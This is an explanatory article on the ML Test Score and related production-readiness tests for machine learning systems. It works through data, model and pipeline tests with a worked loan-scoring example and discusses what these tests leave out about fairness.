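# Production-readiness rubrics for machine learning systems: what the ML Test Score and its successors test, how they are scored, and what they leave out about fairness

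## Machine learning systems in production and the origin of readiness rubrics

A readiness rubric is a list of tests with a scoring rule, which engineers use to judge whether a machine learning system is ready for production, meaning use by real users. The best known comes from *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and three other engineers at Google. It has 28 tests in four sections, which cover the data, the model, the infrastructure around the model and the monitoring of the running system, and a rule for turning a team's results into one number. The rubric is still commonly cited. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026), for example, lists it among the works on what engineers should test in a machine learning system.

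### A loan model from raw data to monitoring

A bank that wants a model to score loan applications starts with raw data: application forms, credit records and the histories of its past loans. Code turns this data into features, the input values the model uses to make predictions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a study of loans from the lender Lending Club, tracks six features: loan amount, interest rate, the ratio of debt to income, annual income, FICO credit score and revolving balance, which is roughly what the applicant owes on credit cards. Many systems use far more. One dataset behind *PDx* (2025), a system for forecasting loan defaults, has 150 features for each loan.

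In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the known outcomes of past loans. Engineers call this supervised learning because every example comes with the right answer, or label. The team then validates the model on past loans kept out of training. If the results are good enough, the team puts the model on a server and serving begins. When an application arrives, code computes its features, the model returns a score, and the bank acts on it. From then on, engineers monitor the incoming data and the predictions for signs that something has broken or that the applicants have changed.

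With loans, the most useful sign is the outcome, which a lender learns only after 12 to 36 months, according to the Lending Club study. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* points out that the lender never learns the outcome for applicants it turned down. Researchers can only estimate what those people would have done.

### Scores, cut-offs and errors

The model score is the number the model assigns to each applicant, here an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The decision threshold is the score above which an applicant gets a positive decision, here a loan.

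Where to put the decision threshold depends on what mistakes cost. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive explanation from Google, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt assume that a bank makes $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. A loan to someone who repays with probability *p* then earns 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is above zero only if *p* exceeds 0.7. The Philadelphia Fed assumes instead that a lender needs four good loans to make up for one default, which gives a break-even point of 0.8. So an applicant whom the same model scores at 0.75 gets a loan under the first assumption and a refusal under the second.

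In an invented example, 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, so here it is 80%. Base rates can change. In the Lending Club data, the default rate ranges from 13% to 27% depending on the year. The bank lends to 700 of the applicants, of whom 640 repay and 60 default. Of the applicants who would repay, 640 out of 800 get a loan, so the true positive rate is 80%. Of those who would default, 60 out of 200 get a loan, so the false positive rate is 30%. Raising the decision threshold generally lowers both rates, so the bank lends to fewer people who would default but also rejects more who would have repaid.

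In the loan example used here, "positive" means repayment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that people who build default models commonly call default the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives.

The break-even calculations above work only if a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment. A model is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives a probability *p*, a share *p* turn out positive. It can be calibrated for applicants as a whole but not for some groups of them. For example, if 1,000 people receive a score of 0.9 and 900 repay, the score is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 736 of the 800 people in one group repay and 164 of the 200 in another do, the same score means a 92% chance of repayment in the first group and an 82% chance in the second.

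Engineers find such differences by measuring a model's quality separately on subsets of the data, called slices, such as applicants in one region or applicants who have never borrowed before. A group is a slice defined by a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age. The calculation is the same for groups as for any other slice, but a difference between two groups can amount to discrimination, while a difference between two regions usually looks like a data problem.

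### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A programmer can test much of this system in the usual way. For example, the code must return a debt-to-income ratio of 0.3 for monthly debts of $1,500 and a monthly income of $5,000. The model's output can't be tested this way, because nobody can write down in advance the correct score for a particular nurse with two credit cards and a car loan. If somebody could, the bank wouldn't need a model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) states more generally that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the behaviour they want in software logic without relying on outside data.

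Breck and colleagues compare training a model to compilation, the step that turns source code into a program that a computer can run. In training, the source is both code and data, so the data need tests just as the code does. The trained model needs the same care as any released program, including monitoring and a quick way to restore the previous version.

A second difficulty is that engineers cannot change one part of a model and test that part alone. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the bank adds a feature for how long applicants have held their jobs, retraining may change the weights of income, existing debt and every other feature. Removing a feature can have the same effect, as can a shift in one feature's values.

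Good performance on loans a model has never seen is not enough to show that it will behave well in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models repeatedly while varying only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that fixes a model's starting state. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary validation does not cover. The team found this pattern in every application it examined, from medical imaging to predictions from health records, with consequences for fairness among other things. Their explanation is that validation checks average performance on data like the training data, and many different models can pass that check. Training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. Two versions of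 the loan model could be equally accurate overall and still treat applicants under 25 quite differently, and the validation result would not reveal which version the bank had.

Despite this, many teams stop at validation. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports that testing in practice is still largely limited to model properties such as accuracy, with little attention to what the surrounding system requires.

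### Technical debt and the road to the rubric

The rubric grew out of a worry about maintenance. Technical debt is the future work a team creates by building something quickly and imperfectly. The article *Technical debt* reproduces the 1992 statement in which Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor. He said that a little debt speeds up development as long as the team soon repays it by rewriting the code, and that every minute spent on the flawed code until then counts as interest.

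Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) brought the idea of technical debt to machine learning in a Google workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, and the 2015 paper expanded it. They argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus others of their own, which are hard to see because they are in the system as a whole and not in any line of code.

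One of their examples applies to the bank. Suppose the loan model uses a risk rating from another department, and that rating has always been a little too high. In training, the model learned to compensate. When the other department fixes its error, the loan model keeps compensating, and its predictions suddenly get worse even though nobody at the bank has changed it. Similarly, a decision threshold set by hand for last year's model may not suit the retrained model.

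Most of the debt lies outside the model. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. They also warn about old code that nobody removes, citing Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code began to run.

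Later researchers have tried to measure technical debt by counting comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, cite an earlier finding by Bhatia and colleagues that such comments are twice as common in machine learning projects as in other software. In their own sample, these comments made up 4.10% of all comments in machine learning projects and 3.95% in projects that use large language models. These figures are rough. The researchers read 377 of the comments that their detector had flagged in the language-model projects, and 166 were false alarms. The method also catches only the debt that programmers notice and admit. Still, the findings support the claim that machine learning code has unusually many shortcuts.

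Sculley and colleagues acknowledged in the conclusion of their 2015 paper that technical debt is a useful metaphor but does not provide a strict metric that a team can track over time. A team that still moves fast cannot take its speed as proof of low debt, because moving fast often creates debt. They could offer only questions for teams to ask themselves, such as how quickly new members get up to speed.

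The readiness rubric filled that gap. In 2016 Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *What's your ML Test Score?*, condensed Google's experience into four pages of tests with a score, and Sculley (2016) presented it as a contributed talk at "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop at the NIPS machine learning conference. The short version already had all four sections, with seven tests in each. The full 2017 paper added advice on how to carry out each test, changed the point scale, and reported on interviews with 36 teams at Google. In it, Breck and colleagues also hoped that a score would encourage more testing of machine learning, as Test Certified, Google's earlier scored ladder for software testing in general, had done with many teams.

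Fairness was a late addition to this work. The 2015 paper discusses debts of data testing, reproducibility, process management and culture, none of which concerns differences between groups of people. The 2016 rubric includes a test for "implicit bias", which it describes as a possible extension of checking important slices. In October of that year, *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (Hardt, 2016) had already introduced Google's research on fair prediction with an example about who will pay back a loan.

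### What kind of system the rubric assumes

Breck and colleagues wrote that their experience came from Google's ad-click prediction and Sibyl, an internal machine learning platform. They focused largely on supervised systems that train continuously on fresh data and return answers very quickly from a server, often using features from streams of logs. They thought most of the tests would also apply to other systems, such as rarely trained models installed on users' devices.

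A loan model fits part of this description because it is supervised and can run on a server. But engineers working on ad-click prediction learn almost at once whether the user clicked, so they can compare predictions with outcomes nearly in real time, while a bank waits a year or more for the same comparison. Breck and colleagues knew that labels can come late and suggested ways around it, but lending is much further than advertising from the systems they knew best. Generative AI is further still, and *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes the rubric as a framework for traditional machine learning that does not address the particular problems of generative systems.

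The rubric covers only what is specific to machine learning. Its authors deliberately left out general software practices, such as thorough unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and an orderly release process. They considered these practices necessary and took them for granted. The 2016 version explicitly assumes that the team keeps its code in a repository, runs automated tests continuously and can compare versions of the system by experiment. A high score therefore presupposes competent software engineering but does not measure it.

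Omitting general software practice does little harm, since other checklists cover it. Omitting fairness matters more, because a loan model can be well built and well monitored and still treat groups unequally. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) at the Philadelphia Fed note that newer credit models predict default better overall but raise concerns about protected groups. They found that at any given decision threshold, people who would repay were less likely to get a loan if they lived in a low- or moderate-income area. A bank could retrain such a model every night, catch every broken feature and roll back every bad release without closing this gap, so a high readiness score doesn't show that a system treats different groups equally.

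## Tests of the data and of model development

The data and model sections of the ML Test Score each contain seven tests of the work a team does before a model reaches any user. Breck and colleagues wrote each test as an assertion, such as "All features are beneficial". They recommended that teams check each assertion as often as they can and fix the system when one is false. The data tests come first with reason, because errors in the input can cancel out everything a team gains from a better algorithm, as Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*.

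### A schema of expectations

The first data test, Data 1, requires a schema, a written list of what the team expects of each feature. The schema gives the feature's type, its permitted values and how often it may be missing. For example, Breck and colleagues write that an adult is surely between one and ten feet tall. A program then checks every new batch of data against the schema. This catches corrupted or misread data that would otherwise go straight into training, because a learning algorithm will fit a model to an income of −1 as it would to any other number.

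Suppose a bank receives 20,000 loan applications in a week and checks four features. All the numbers here are invented.

| Feature | Permitted values | Records that must have a value | This week's batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit score | 300 to 850 | at least 99% | 99.5% have a value, all in range | pass |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0 to 2 | at least 98% | all have a value, but 4,000 are between 5 and 60 | fail |
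| Annual income | $0 to $5 million | 95% to 99% | 93% have a value, all in range | fail |
| Purpose of loan | car, home, debts, other | 100% | all have a value, but 120 are "medical" | fail |

The strange ratios come from a branch that has started sending percentages, so that 0.35 arrives as 35. The 1,400 missing incomes probably come from a broken form. The "medical" loans may be valid, if the bank added a new purpose and forgot to update the schema. The guide to TensorFlow Data Validation, a free Google library for such checks, describes a similar case, in which an unknown payment type appears in under 1% of records. The library can detect the mismatch, but an engineer has to decide whether to add the new type to the schema or correct the data before training.

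The rule sets an upper limit of 99% on the share of records with an income because some applicants always leave the field blank, so a column with no blanks is suspicious. Suppose a programmer fills the blanks with zeros. Every record now has an income, and zero is in the permitted range. The upper limit would catch the error, but a rule with only a minimum would pass the batch, and the model would learn from 1,400 applicants with false incomes of zero. *Manage missing data with GX*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source checking tool Great Expectations, describes the same error with account numbers. A blank means that the number is unknown, while a zero looks like a real account. One of the tool's checks can require that between 90% and 95% of a column's entries have a value.

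Range checks miss errors that produce plausible values. If a branch sends monthly incomes instead of annual ones, $5,000 is still in range. A team has to look at the whole column to catch this. Great Expectations' *Validate data distribution with GX* recommends combining checks on the column's mean, its quantiles (such as the median) and its overall shape. TensorFlow's library can also compare one day's training data with the previous day's. The TensorFlow guide's example sets the tolerance at 0.01, so the library raises an alert if any payment type's share of the records changes by more than one percentage point.

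This tolerance is very strict for a small system. If a system receives 1,000 records a day and the true share of a payment type is always 50%, the difference in its observed share between two days has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. That difference would exceed the tolerance by chance alone on more than six days in ten, and engineers would soon stop reading the alerts.

### Who writes the checks now

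Breck and colleagues suggested two ways to write a schema. A team can compute statistics from its training data and adjust them using its knowledge of the subject. It can also write down its expectations before looking at the data, which guards against anchoring, the tendency to accept whatever number one sees first. TensorFlow's library automates the first way by drafting a schema from the statistics, and its developers strongly advise users to review the draft. Without that review, a schema drafted from the bank's batch above could permit debt-to-income ratios of 60.

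Practitioners usually switch from inspecting data by eye to checking it automatically when a prototype goes into production. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 European practitioners about this step. All of them had built their prototypes in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, so they could see a strange column as they worked. Nobody inspects the data this way in production, so several had written tests for value ranges, expected features and missing values instead. One had made the tests stop the whole pipeline when the data were bad, to keep wrong figures out of reports. The interviews give a good description of how this works, but with only 13 participants, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, they can't show how common it is.

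The tools offer much the same checks. Amazon's cloud service has a one-line rule (AWS, *Completeness*) that requires more than 95% of a column's values to be present. Ahmed (2026), in *CTML*, describes a testing framework that can reject a dataset with more than 5% missing values, a temperature outside −50°C to 150°C, or an end date earlier than its start date. It also checks for duplicate records, which can make a model seem better than it is. Ahmed tried the framework on 10,000 synthetic sensor readings, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work on messier real data. Great Expectations (2026) announced in May that FICO, the company behind the credit score, was acquiring its hosted product, which closed to the public on June 1. The free version continues under another company, Fivetran.

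Newer work tries to make the rules easier to write. In *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026), a subject expert, who need not be a programmer, picks a template for a type of problem and fills in its parameters. The expert then tests that the rule works before adding it to a library. *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (2026) uses an AI agent to write the rules. A second agent checks that each rule refers to columns that exist, treats them as the right type and sets limits that are plausible given the values in the dataset. It may send a rule back with reasons but may not change it. These checks catch rules that cannot run, but they are weaker protection against rules that run and are wrong, because limits that fit faulty data will look plausible to an agent that checks them against the same data.

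### Whether a feature earns its place

Data 2 tests whether every feature is beneficial, and Data 3 tests whether any feature adds too much overhead. Both guard against the habit of adding every available feature in case it helps.

Breck and colleagues suggest measuring a feature's benefit by correlating it with the outcome, training a model on it alone or with one other feature, or retraining the full model without it. These methods can disagree. For example, a loan model might use both an applicant's total debt and the monthly payments on it. Each predicts default well alone, but removing either one barely changes the model, because the other carries nearly the same information. A team that compared each removal only with the full model could conclude that both features were useless and delete both. The removal method is also slow, since a dataset with 150 features, like the one behind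 *PDx*, requires 150 training runs in addition to the full model.

A feature's cost includes the time and memory it needs when the model is in use, which a program can measure. It also includes the risk of depending on somebody else's data, which is harder to quantify. Several Google teams told Breck and colleagues that a much larger service produced their features, so its engineers would notice any problem. Breck and colleagues replied that the smaller team may need something from the data that the larger team never checks. A practitioner interviewed by Shome and colleagues described a near miss of this kind. Developers had not told the operations team about their decisions, to save time on coordination, and a changed database query introduced errors that did not stop the pipeline. The practitioner estimated the possible damage at close to millions of euros. The company later added automatic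 alerts.

### Permission, privacy and speed

Engineers try out many features during development, including some that the project may prohibit. Data 4 requires a program that enforces the project's own rules, such as a ban on deprecated features, on anything derived from user data, or on a particular feature such as age (whether such a ban makes a model fairer is a separate question). The simplest version compares the model's features with a list of banned ones and blocks the release if they overlap. This catches experimental features that would otherwise reach production by accident. It does not catch a close proxy for age, such as "years since leaving school", unless that is also on the list.

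Data 5 is about privacy. Teams generally know that they must remove names and other identifying details, but a programming error can reintroduce them when data are converted between formats. These details can even appear in a vocabulary file, the list of words that a text model recognises. Breck and colleagues ask teams to test that access to pipeline data is as restricted as access to the raw data, and that a user's deletion request reaches the training data and any model trained on them. A team could test the training data by creating a fictitious customer, requesting its deletion and searching for it the next day. Removing a person's data from a model is harder because there is no row to delete, and the surest remedy is to retrain the model without those data.

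Data 6 tests whether the team can add new features quickly, so that it can respond when the world changes. In 2017 Breck and colleagues wrote that highly efficient teams could take a feature from idea to production in one to two months, even on very large systems. Several teams distinguished between new combinations of data they already had and data from a new source. Using a new source can mean negotiating with its owners, and if the system has only just begun to record the data, the team must reconstruct past values or wait for new ones to accumulate. Adding features quickly conflicts with the care over privacy that Data 5 requires, and the rubric gives privacy priority.

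### The code that computes features

Data 7 requires tests for all the code that creates features. Teams skip it because the code looks too simple to be wrong. One team found during its interview with Breck and colleagues that a thousand-line file producing its features had no tests.

Validating the model is a poor substitute for unit-testing the code that computes its features, because the same code usually prepares both the training and validation data. Suppose the code calculates the ratio of monthly debt payments to income, but counts only the first applicant's income on joint applications. For a couple who earn $3,000 and $2,000 a month and owe $1,500 a month, it returns 0.5 instead of 0.3. The team then trains and validates the model on equally wrong ratios, and the result looks normal or perhaps slightly disappointing. A unit test with this one couple would find the bug in a fraction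 of a second.

Such tests often run on made-up records. The practitioners in the study by Shome and colleagues found these records useful for testing code but warned that they lack the scale and statistical patterns of real data. A test with made-up records checks the code against the programmer's assumptions about the data, so a team also needs the schema.

### Images, sound and missing labels

Teams that worked only with images or audio told Breck and colleagues that many of the data tests did not seem to apply to them. The tests suit features such as income in a loan application, which has a clear meaning and a sensible range. But the brightness of the 5,000th pixel in a photograph can take any permitted value, and it is pointless to ask whether that pixel is beneficial.

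The ML Test Score states that inspecting the raw data by hand remains important in such settings, as does LIME-style importance analysis, which alters parts of an input to see which ones affect the prediction. These checks can reveal an unbalanced dataset or a suspiciously consistent background. For example, if an insurer photographed every damaged car in the same garage, a model could learn to recognise the garage.

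This answer is reasonable, but much of the complaint still holds, because the answer replaces an automatic check with a person looking at pictures, which is slow and hard to repeat every night. The complaint is still overstated. The privacy tests apply to faces and voices at least as strongly as to loan forms, and so do the tests of feature code to the code that crops photographs or cuts up recordings. Tools have narrowed the gap a little. TensorFlow's library can now compute statistics for images and text if users turn this option on.

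Another gap, which affects every kind of data, is that the data tests cover features and barely address labels. One Google group had data too varied for human raters to label feasibly, so it wrote a simple set of rules to produce labels and trained a model on them. Raters judged the rules good and the model much better. Breck and colleagues acknowledged that such rules need their own tests, which the rubric does not include.

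### Reviewed and versioned specifications

The first five model tests check whether the team developed the model carefully, and tests 6 and 7, on slices and inclusion, check whether it works for all of its users. Model 1 checks that a colleague has reviewed every model specification (the code that defines the model and how to train it) and that the team keeps it in a repository with its full history. Otherwise, an engineer could train a production model from a private copy with a few unrecorded changes, and nobody could rebuild it. If the loan model starts rejecting every applicant in one city, the team needs the exact code to retrain the model with corrected data or to find the change responsible.

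In *Project smells* (2022), van Oort, Cruz and colleagues tried out their program mllint at the bank ING. It checks machine learning projects for version control of the code and, separately, of the data, because a team needs both to rebuild a model.

### From offline loss to real impact

Engineers train and compare models with an offline measure, one they can compute from stored data. A common choice is log-loss, which for each case is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to what happened. If a loan was repaid, a model that gave repayment a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on that loan, and one that gave it 0.2 has a loss of 1.609. The business, however, cares about outcomes such as revenue or user satisfaction. Model 2 tests whether the offline measure moves together with those outcomes.

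A model's loss can fall without any benefit to the business using it. Suppose a new loan model raises the scores of many good applicants from 0.90 to 0.95. The loss on each falls by about half, from 0.105 to 0.051. But if the decision threshold is 0.7, all of these applicants would have received a loan anyway, so the bank earns nothing from the improvement.

Offline tests on stored data cannot measure how often users click or how long they read, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Learning Testing*. An A/B test can measure this by giving two groups of users different models and comparing the results. Breck and colleagues propose a small A/B test in which one model is deliberately worse. Good improvements are rare and take months, but developers can quickly make a model worse by a chosen amount, for instance by removing features.

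In an invented example, an advertising system's model has a log-loss of 0.400 and earns $50.00 per thousand visits. The team makes two degraded versions, with losses of 0.410 and 0.420, and shows each to a small random share of visitors. They earn $49.25 and $48.50, so each increase of 0.01 in the loss reduces revenue by 75 cents per thousand visits, or 1.5%. An idea that would lower the loss by 0.002 should therefore be worth about 15 cents per thousand visits, and the team can decide whether that justifies a month's work. If both degraded versions had earned $50.00, the team would have learned that it was optimising the wrong metric.

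The estimate assumes that improving the model would gain as much as worsening it by the same amount loses. This is plausible for small changes but doubtful for large ones. The test also needs enough visitors to distinguish a 75-cent difference from chance, and it gives some of them worse service, which hardly matters with advertisements. A bank that ran such a test would refuse loans to people who deserved them, make loans to people who could not repay, and wait a year or more for the result.

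### Tuning, age and a simpler rival

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Model 3 checks that the team has tuned all of them. A grid search tries every combination, so four learning rates, three depths and three strengths of regularisation (a penalty that discourages overly complicated models) require 36 training runs. Without tuning, a team may abandon a good design because of one bad setting. Breck and colleagues add that a search can also uncover hidden reliability problems. For example, a model that works at one learning rate but fails at the next higher one is risky to retrain every night.

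Model 4 tests whether the team knows how a model's quality changes as it ages. The suggested method is again a small A/B test, this time with old models. Testing models of several ages gives a curve of quality against age. If a month-old model does as well as a fresh one but a six-month-old model does 4% worse, retraining daily wastes money and retraining yearly is too infrequent. The curve is hard to draw when labels are slow or expensive to get, but lenders can approximate it by training on one year's loans and testing on those of each later year. Two practitioners in the study by Shome and colleagues ran a related test before release, using data with week-by-week shifts like those they had seen in production.

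Model 5 checks that a simpler model is not better. The team regularly trains a very simple model, such as a linear model with a handful of features, and compares it with the more complex one. If the simple model performs better, there is probably a bug in the complex model or in the pipeline that feeds it. If it performs only slightly worse, the team has to ask why it is maintaining the complex model. The comparison is only fair if the team has tuned both models, so this test depends on Model 3.

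### What a program can check on its own

When van Oort and colleagues designed mllint, they graded published good practices by how reliably a program could verify them. Checking that input data are complete and balanced got the best grade. Continuous integration, which means running tests automatically after every code change, got a middling grade because a program can detect that a project has set it up but not whether it runs the right tests. Establishing values for responsible AI got the worst grade because nothing in a project's files can show that a team holds them. The 12 tests also vary in how reliably a program could verify them.

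| Test | What a program can do | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data 1: schema | compare every batch with the schema | the limits, and whether a mismatch is an error |
| Data 2: benefit | retrain without each feature | how much benefit is enough |
| Data 3: cost | measure time and memory | whether a dependency is worth its risk |
| Data 4: permitted features | block a model that uses a banned feature | what to ban |
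| Data 5: privacy | test access rights and deletion | which data are sensitive |
| Data 6: speed | record the time from proposal to release | how fast is fast enough |
| Data 7: feature code | run the unit tests | which cases to test, and the right answers |
| Model 1: specifications | refuse code that no colleague has approved | whether the code is right |
| Model 2: offline and online | assign users and compare results | which impact matters, and what harm to users is acceptable |
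| Model 3: tuning | search the combinations | which settings to try, and when to stop |
| Model 4: staleness | draw the curve of quality against age | how much loss is tolerable |
| Model 5: simpler model | train the rival and compare | whether a small gain justifies the complexity |

Only Data 1, Data 4 and Data 7 can run unattended every night and give a clear pass or fail, and only after somebody has written good rules for them. Model 1 doesn't qualify, because although a repository can refuse any change that lacks a colleague's approval, it can't check whether the colleague read the code before clicking "approve".

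## Tests of the pipeline, of serving and of the running system

After colleagues approve a model specification, a chain of programs trains the model, checks it and puts it on a server. The ML Test Score has seven infrastructure tests for this chain and seven monitoring tests for the system once people are using it.

### Training the same model twice

Infra 1 requires training to be reproducible, so that training twice on the same data produces identical models. This is most useful when engineers change code. Suppose an engineer at the bank rewrites the slow code that computes debt-to-income ratios. The engineer can train one model with the old code and one with the new, and if training is reproducible, any difference between the models must come from the rewrite. If two runs of the old code already produce different models, it is hard to tell whether the rewrite caused a difference.

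In practice, two training runs often differ. Engineers can seed the random number generator, but Breck and colleagues warn that this is not enough. Parts of the model may be initialized in a different order on each run and so receive different random numbers. Parallel processes may also take the training examples in an unpredictable order.

Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because computers round. A computer that kept only four significant digits would compute (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, since it would round down twice, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1,001. Real hardware keeps more digits but still rounds, and graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, so the order can vary between runs. The resulting differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit in a model's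 initial parameters leads to a very different final model. Two runs of the loan model might score the same applicant at 0.69 and 0.71, on opposite sides of a 0.7 decision threshold.

Many software libraries have a "deterministic mode" that guarantees the same result only on the same machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can rerun any single training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum, computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and defined the order of the training data independently of the number of machines. Fixing the order of operations slows computation, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed when a language model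 is in use. It also reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, made its training deterministic from end to end, so exact reproducibility is possible even for very large models if a team accepts slower computation.

Breck and colleagues suggest combining several models as an easier partial remedy. If an applicant's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 between independent training runs, the average score of nine independently trained models has a standard deviation of 0.01. Decisions change less from one retraining to the next, but the combined models aren't identical, so the engineer with the rewritten code still can't make an exact comparison.

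### One training step as a unit test

Infra 2 requires unit tests of the model specification. A unit test should take seconds, but training may take days. Breck and colleagues found that a very small test catches many common mistakes in using a machine learning library. The test generates random data and trains the model for one step of gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

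Suppose a simple loan model has two features, with both weights at zero. The test uses a made-up applicant who repays and has feature values 0.5 and −1. The predicted probability of repayment is 0.5, so the log-loss is 0.693. In this kind of model, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the prediction error, 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, times the feature value, which gives −0.25 and 0.5. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.025 and −0.05. The predicted probability rises to 0.516, and the loss falls to 0.662.

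A test can find bugs by training the model for one step on made-up data for an applicant. If the specification calls for three features and the data has only two, the program crashes immediately rather than after an hour of loading data. If the second feature's weight is still exactly zero after the step, that feature probably isn't connected to the model. Another test interrupts training and checks that it can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model.

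These tests show that the code runs, but not that a new algorithm is correct. To check correctness, Breck and colleagues suggest training for a few steps and checking that the loss falls, or making the model memorise a little data. A network that cannot memorise 20 loan applications probably has a bug. A test can also check one part of the calculation, for example that a network that reads a sequence processes each element exactly once. Breck and colleagues advise against "golden tests", which partly train a model and compare it with a stored result. Such a test can fail because of harmless randomness and gives little clue to the cause, so engineers may be tempted to replace the stored result without investigating. Some checks are now available ready-made. *torchtest2* (2026), for instance, offers sanity checks in a single call for models written with the PyTorch library.

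### Testing the whole chain

A team may thoroughly test its own part of the pipeline and still miss an error that only causes trouble several stages later. Infra 3 therefore requires an automatic test of the whole chain, from assembling the training data to deploying the model on a server. At the bank, a program could take 5,000 old applications, compute their features, train a small model, validate it, load it into a test server and request a score. Breck and colleagues recommend running such a test continuously and with every new release of the model or server. A version with little data gives fast feedback, and a slower one, run less often, stays closer to real conditions.

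Even a full test covers only the situations its writers thought of. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to speed up its AI programming tool, Claude Code, by deleting old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The change had passed several code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, but the bug appeared only in sessions that users resumed after a break, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

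### Two limits for a new model

Infra 4 requires a release gate, an automatic check that can stop a newly trained model from being served. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes such a gate in Google's platform for machine learning pipelines. The gate checks that a new model is safe to serve, meaning that it does not crash the server when it is loaded or receives bad inputs, and does not use too much memory or processor time. It also checks the quality of the predictions against both a fixed limit and a baseline, such as the model now in production.

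Breck and colleagues recommend two quality limits, a loose tolerance on a validation set to catch slow decline over many versions and a tighter tolerance on the difference from the previous version to catch sudden drops.

Suppose the bank launches a model with a log-loss of 0.400 on a fixed validation set. The bank requires every later model to have a loss of at most 0.420 and no more than 0.005 above that of the model it would replace. The two histories below use invented numbers.

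| Model | Log-loss | Change from the served model | At most 0.420? | At most 0.005 worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline, version 1 | 0.403 | +0.003 | pass | pass |
| Slow decline, version 6 | 0.418 | +0.003 | pass | pass |
| Slow decline, version 7 | 0.421 | +0.003 | **fail** | pass |
| Sudden drop, version 1 | 0.401 | +0.001 | pass | pass |
| Sudden drop, version 2 | 0.412 | +0.011 | pass | **fail** |

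In the first history, each version is slightly worse than the one before. The comparison with the previous model would let this decline continue indefinitely, but version 7 fails the fixed limit. In the second, half the training data may have gone missing one night. Version 2 is still well within the fixed limit, so only the comparison reveals the problem.

The test must compare each new model with the model in service, not the last one trained. Otherwise, if the next night's model also had a loss of 0.412, its loss would match that of the rejected version 2 and it would pass.

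Random variation in training makes a tight limit hard to set. If retraining on equivalent data gives losses with a standard deviation of 0.002, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 0.0028. A harmless new model's loss would then be more than 0.005 higher than the old one's about 4% of the time, and a bank that retrained every night would block a good model roughly once a month. The bank could widen the limit, train several models and average them, or accept the interruptions.

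The fixed limit has a different weakness, because the validation set gets old. A model trained on this year's applicants may do worse on applicants from three years ago and better on those who apply tomorrow. The bank has to refresh the set from time to time and then measure the served model again on the new data, since losses on different sets aren't comparable.

Baylor and colleagues found that most bugs changed the quality measures so much that loose limits caught them, but acknowledged that they may have missed subtle bugs. Loose limits were still useful at the Google Play app store, where comparing each new model with the one in production kept engineers from accidentally releasing models whose training a system failure had cut short.

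A release gate also can't catch a fault that doesn't show up in its validation data. Baylor and colleagues give the example of training data that accidentally include the label. A loan model might use the number of letters the bank sent about late payments. This number predicts default very well in old records, so the model passes validation, but when someone applies for a loan, the bank has not yet sent any letters. A sudden large improvement should therefore make a team suspicious too.

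Sometimes the validation set isn't broad enough. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's answers in its programming tool. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

### Following a single case through the model

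Infra 5 requires a way to feed in one example and inspect every step of the calculation, so that engineers can see how the model arrived at a bizarre prediction. Breck and colleagues suggest an internal tool that lets users enter examples and see how a particular version of the model handles them.

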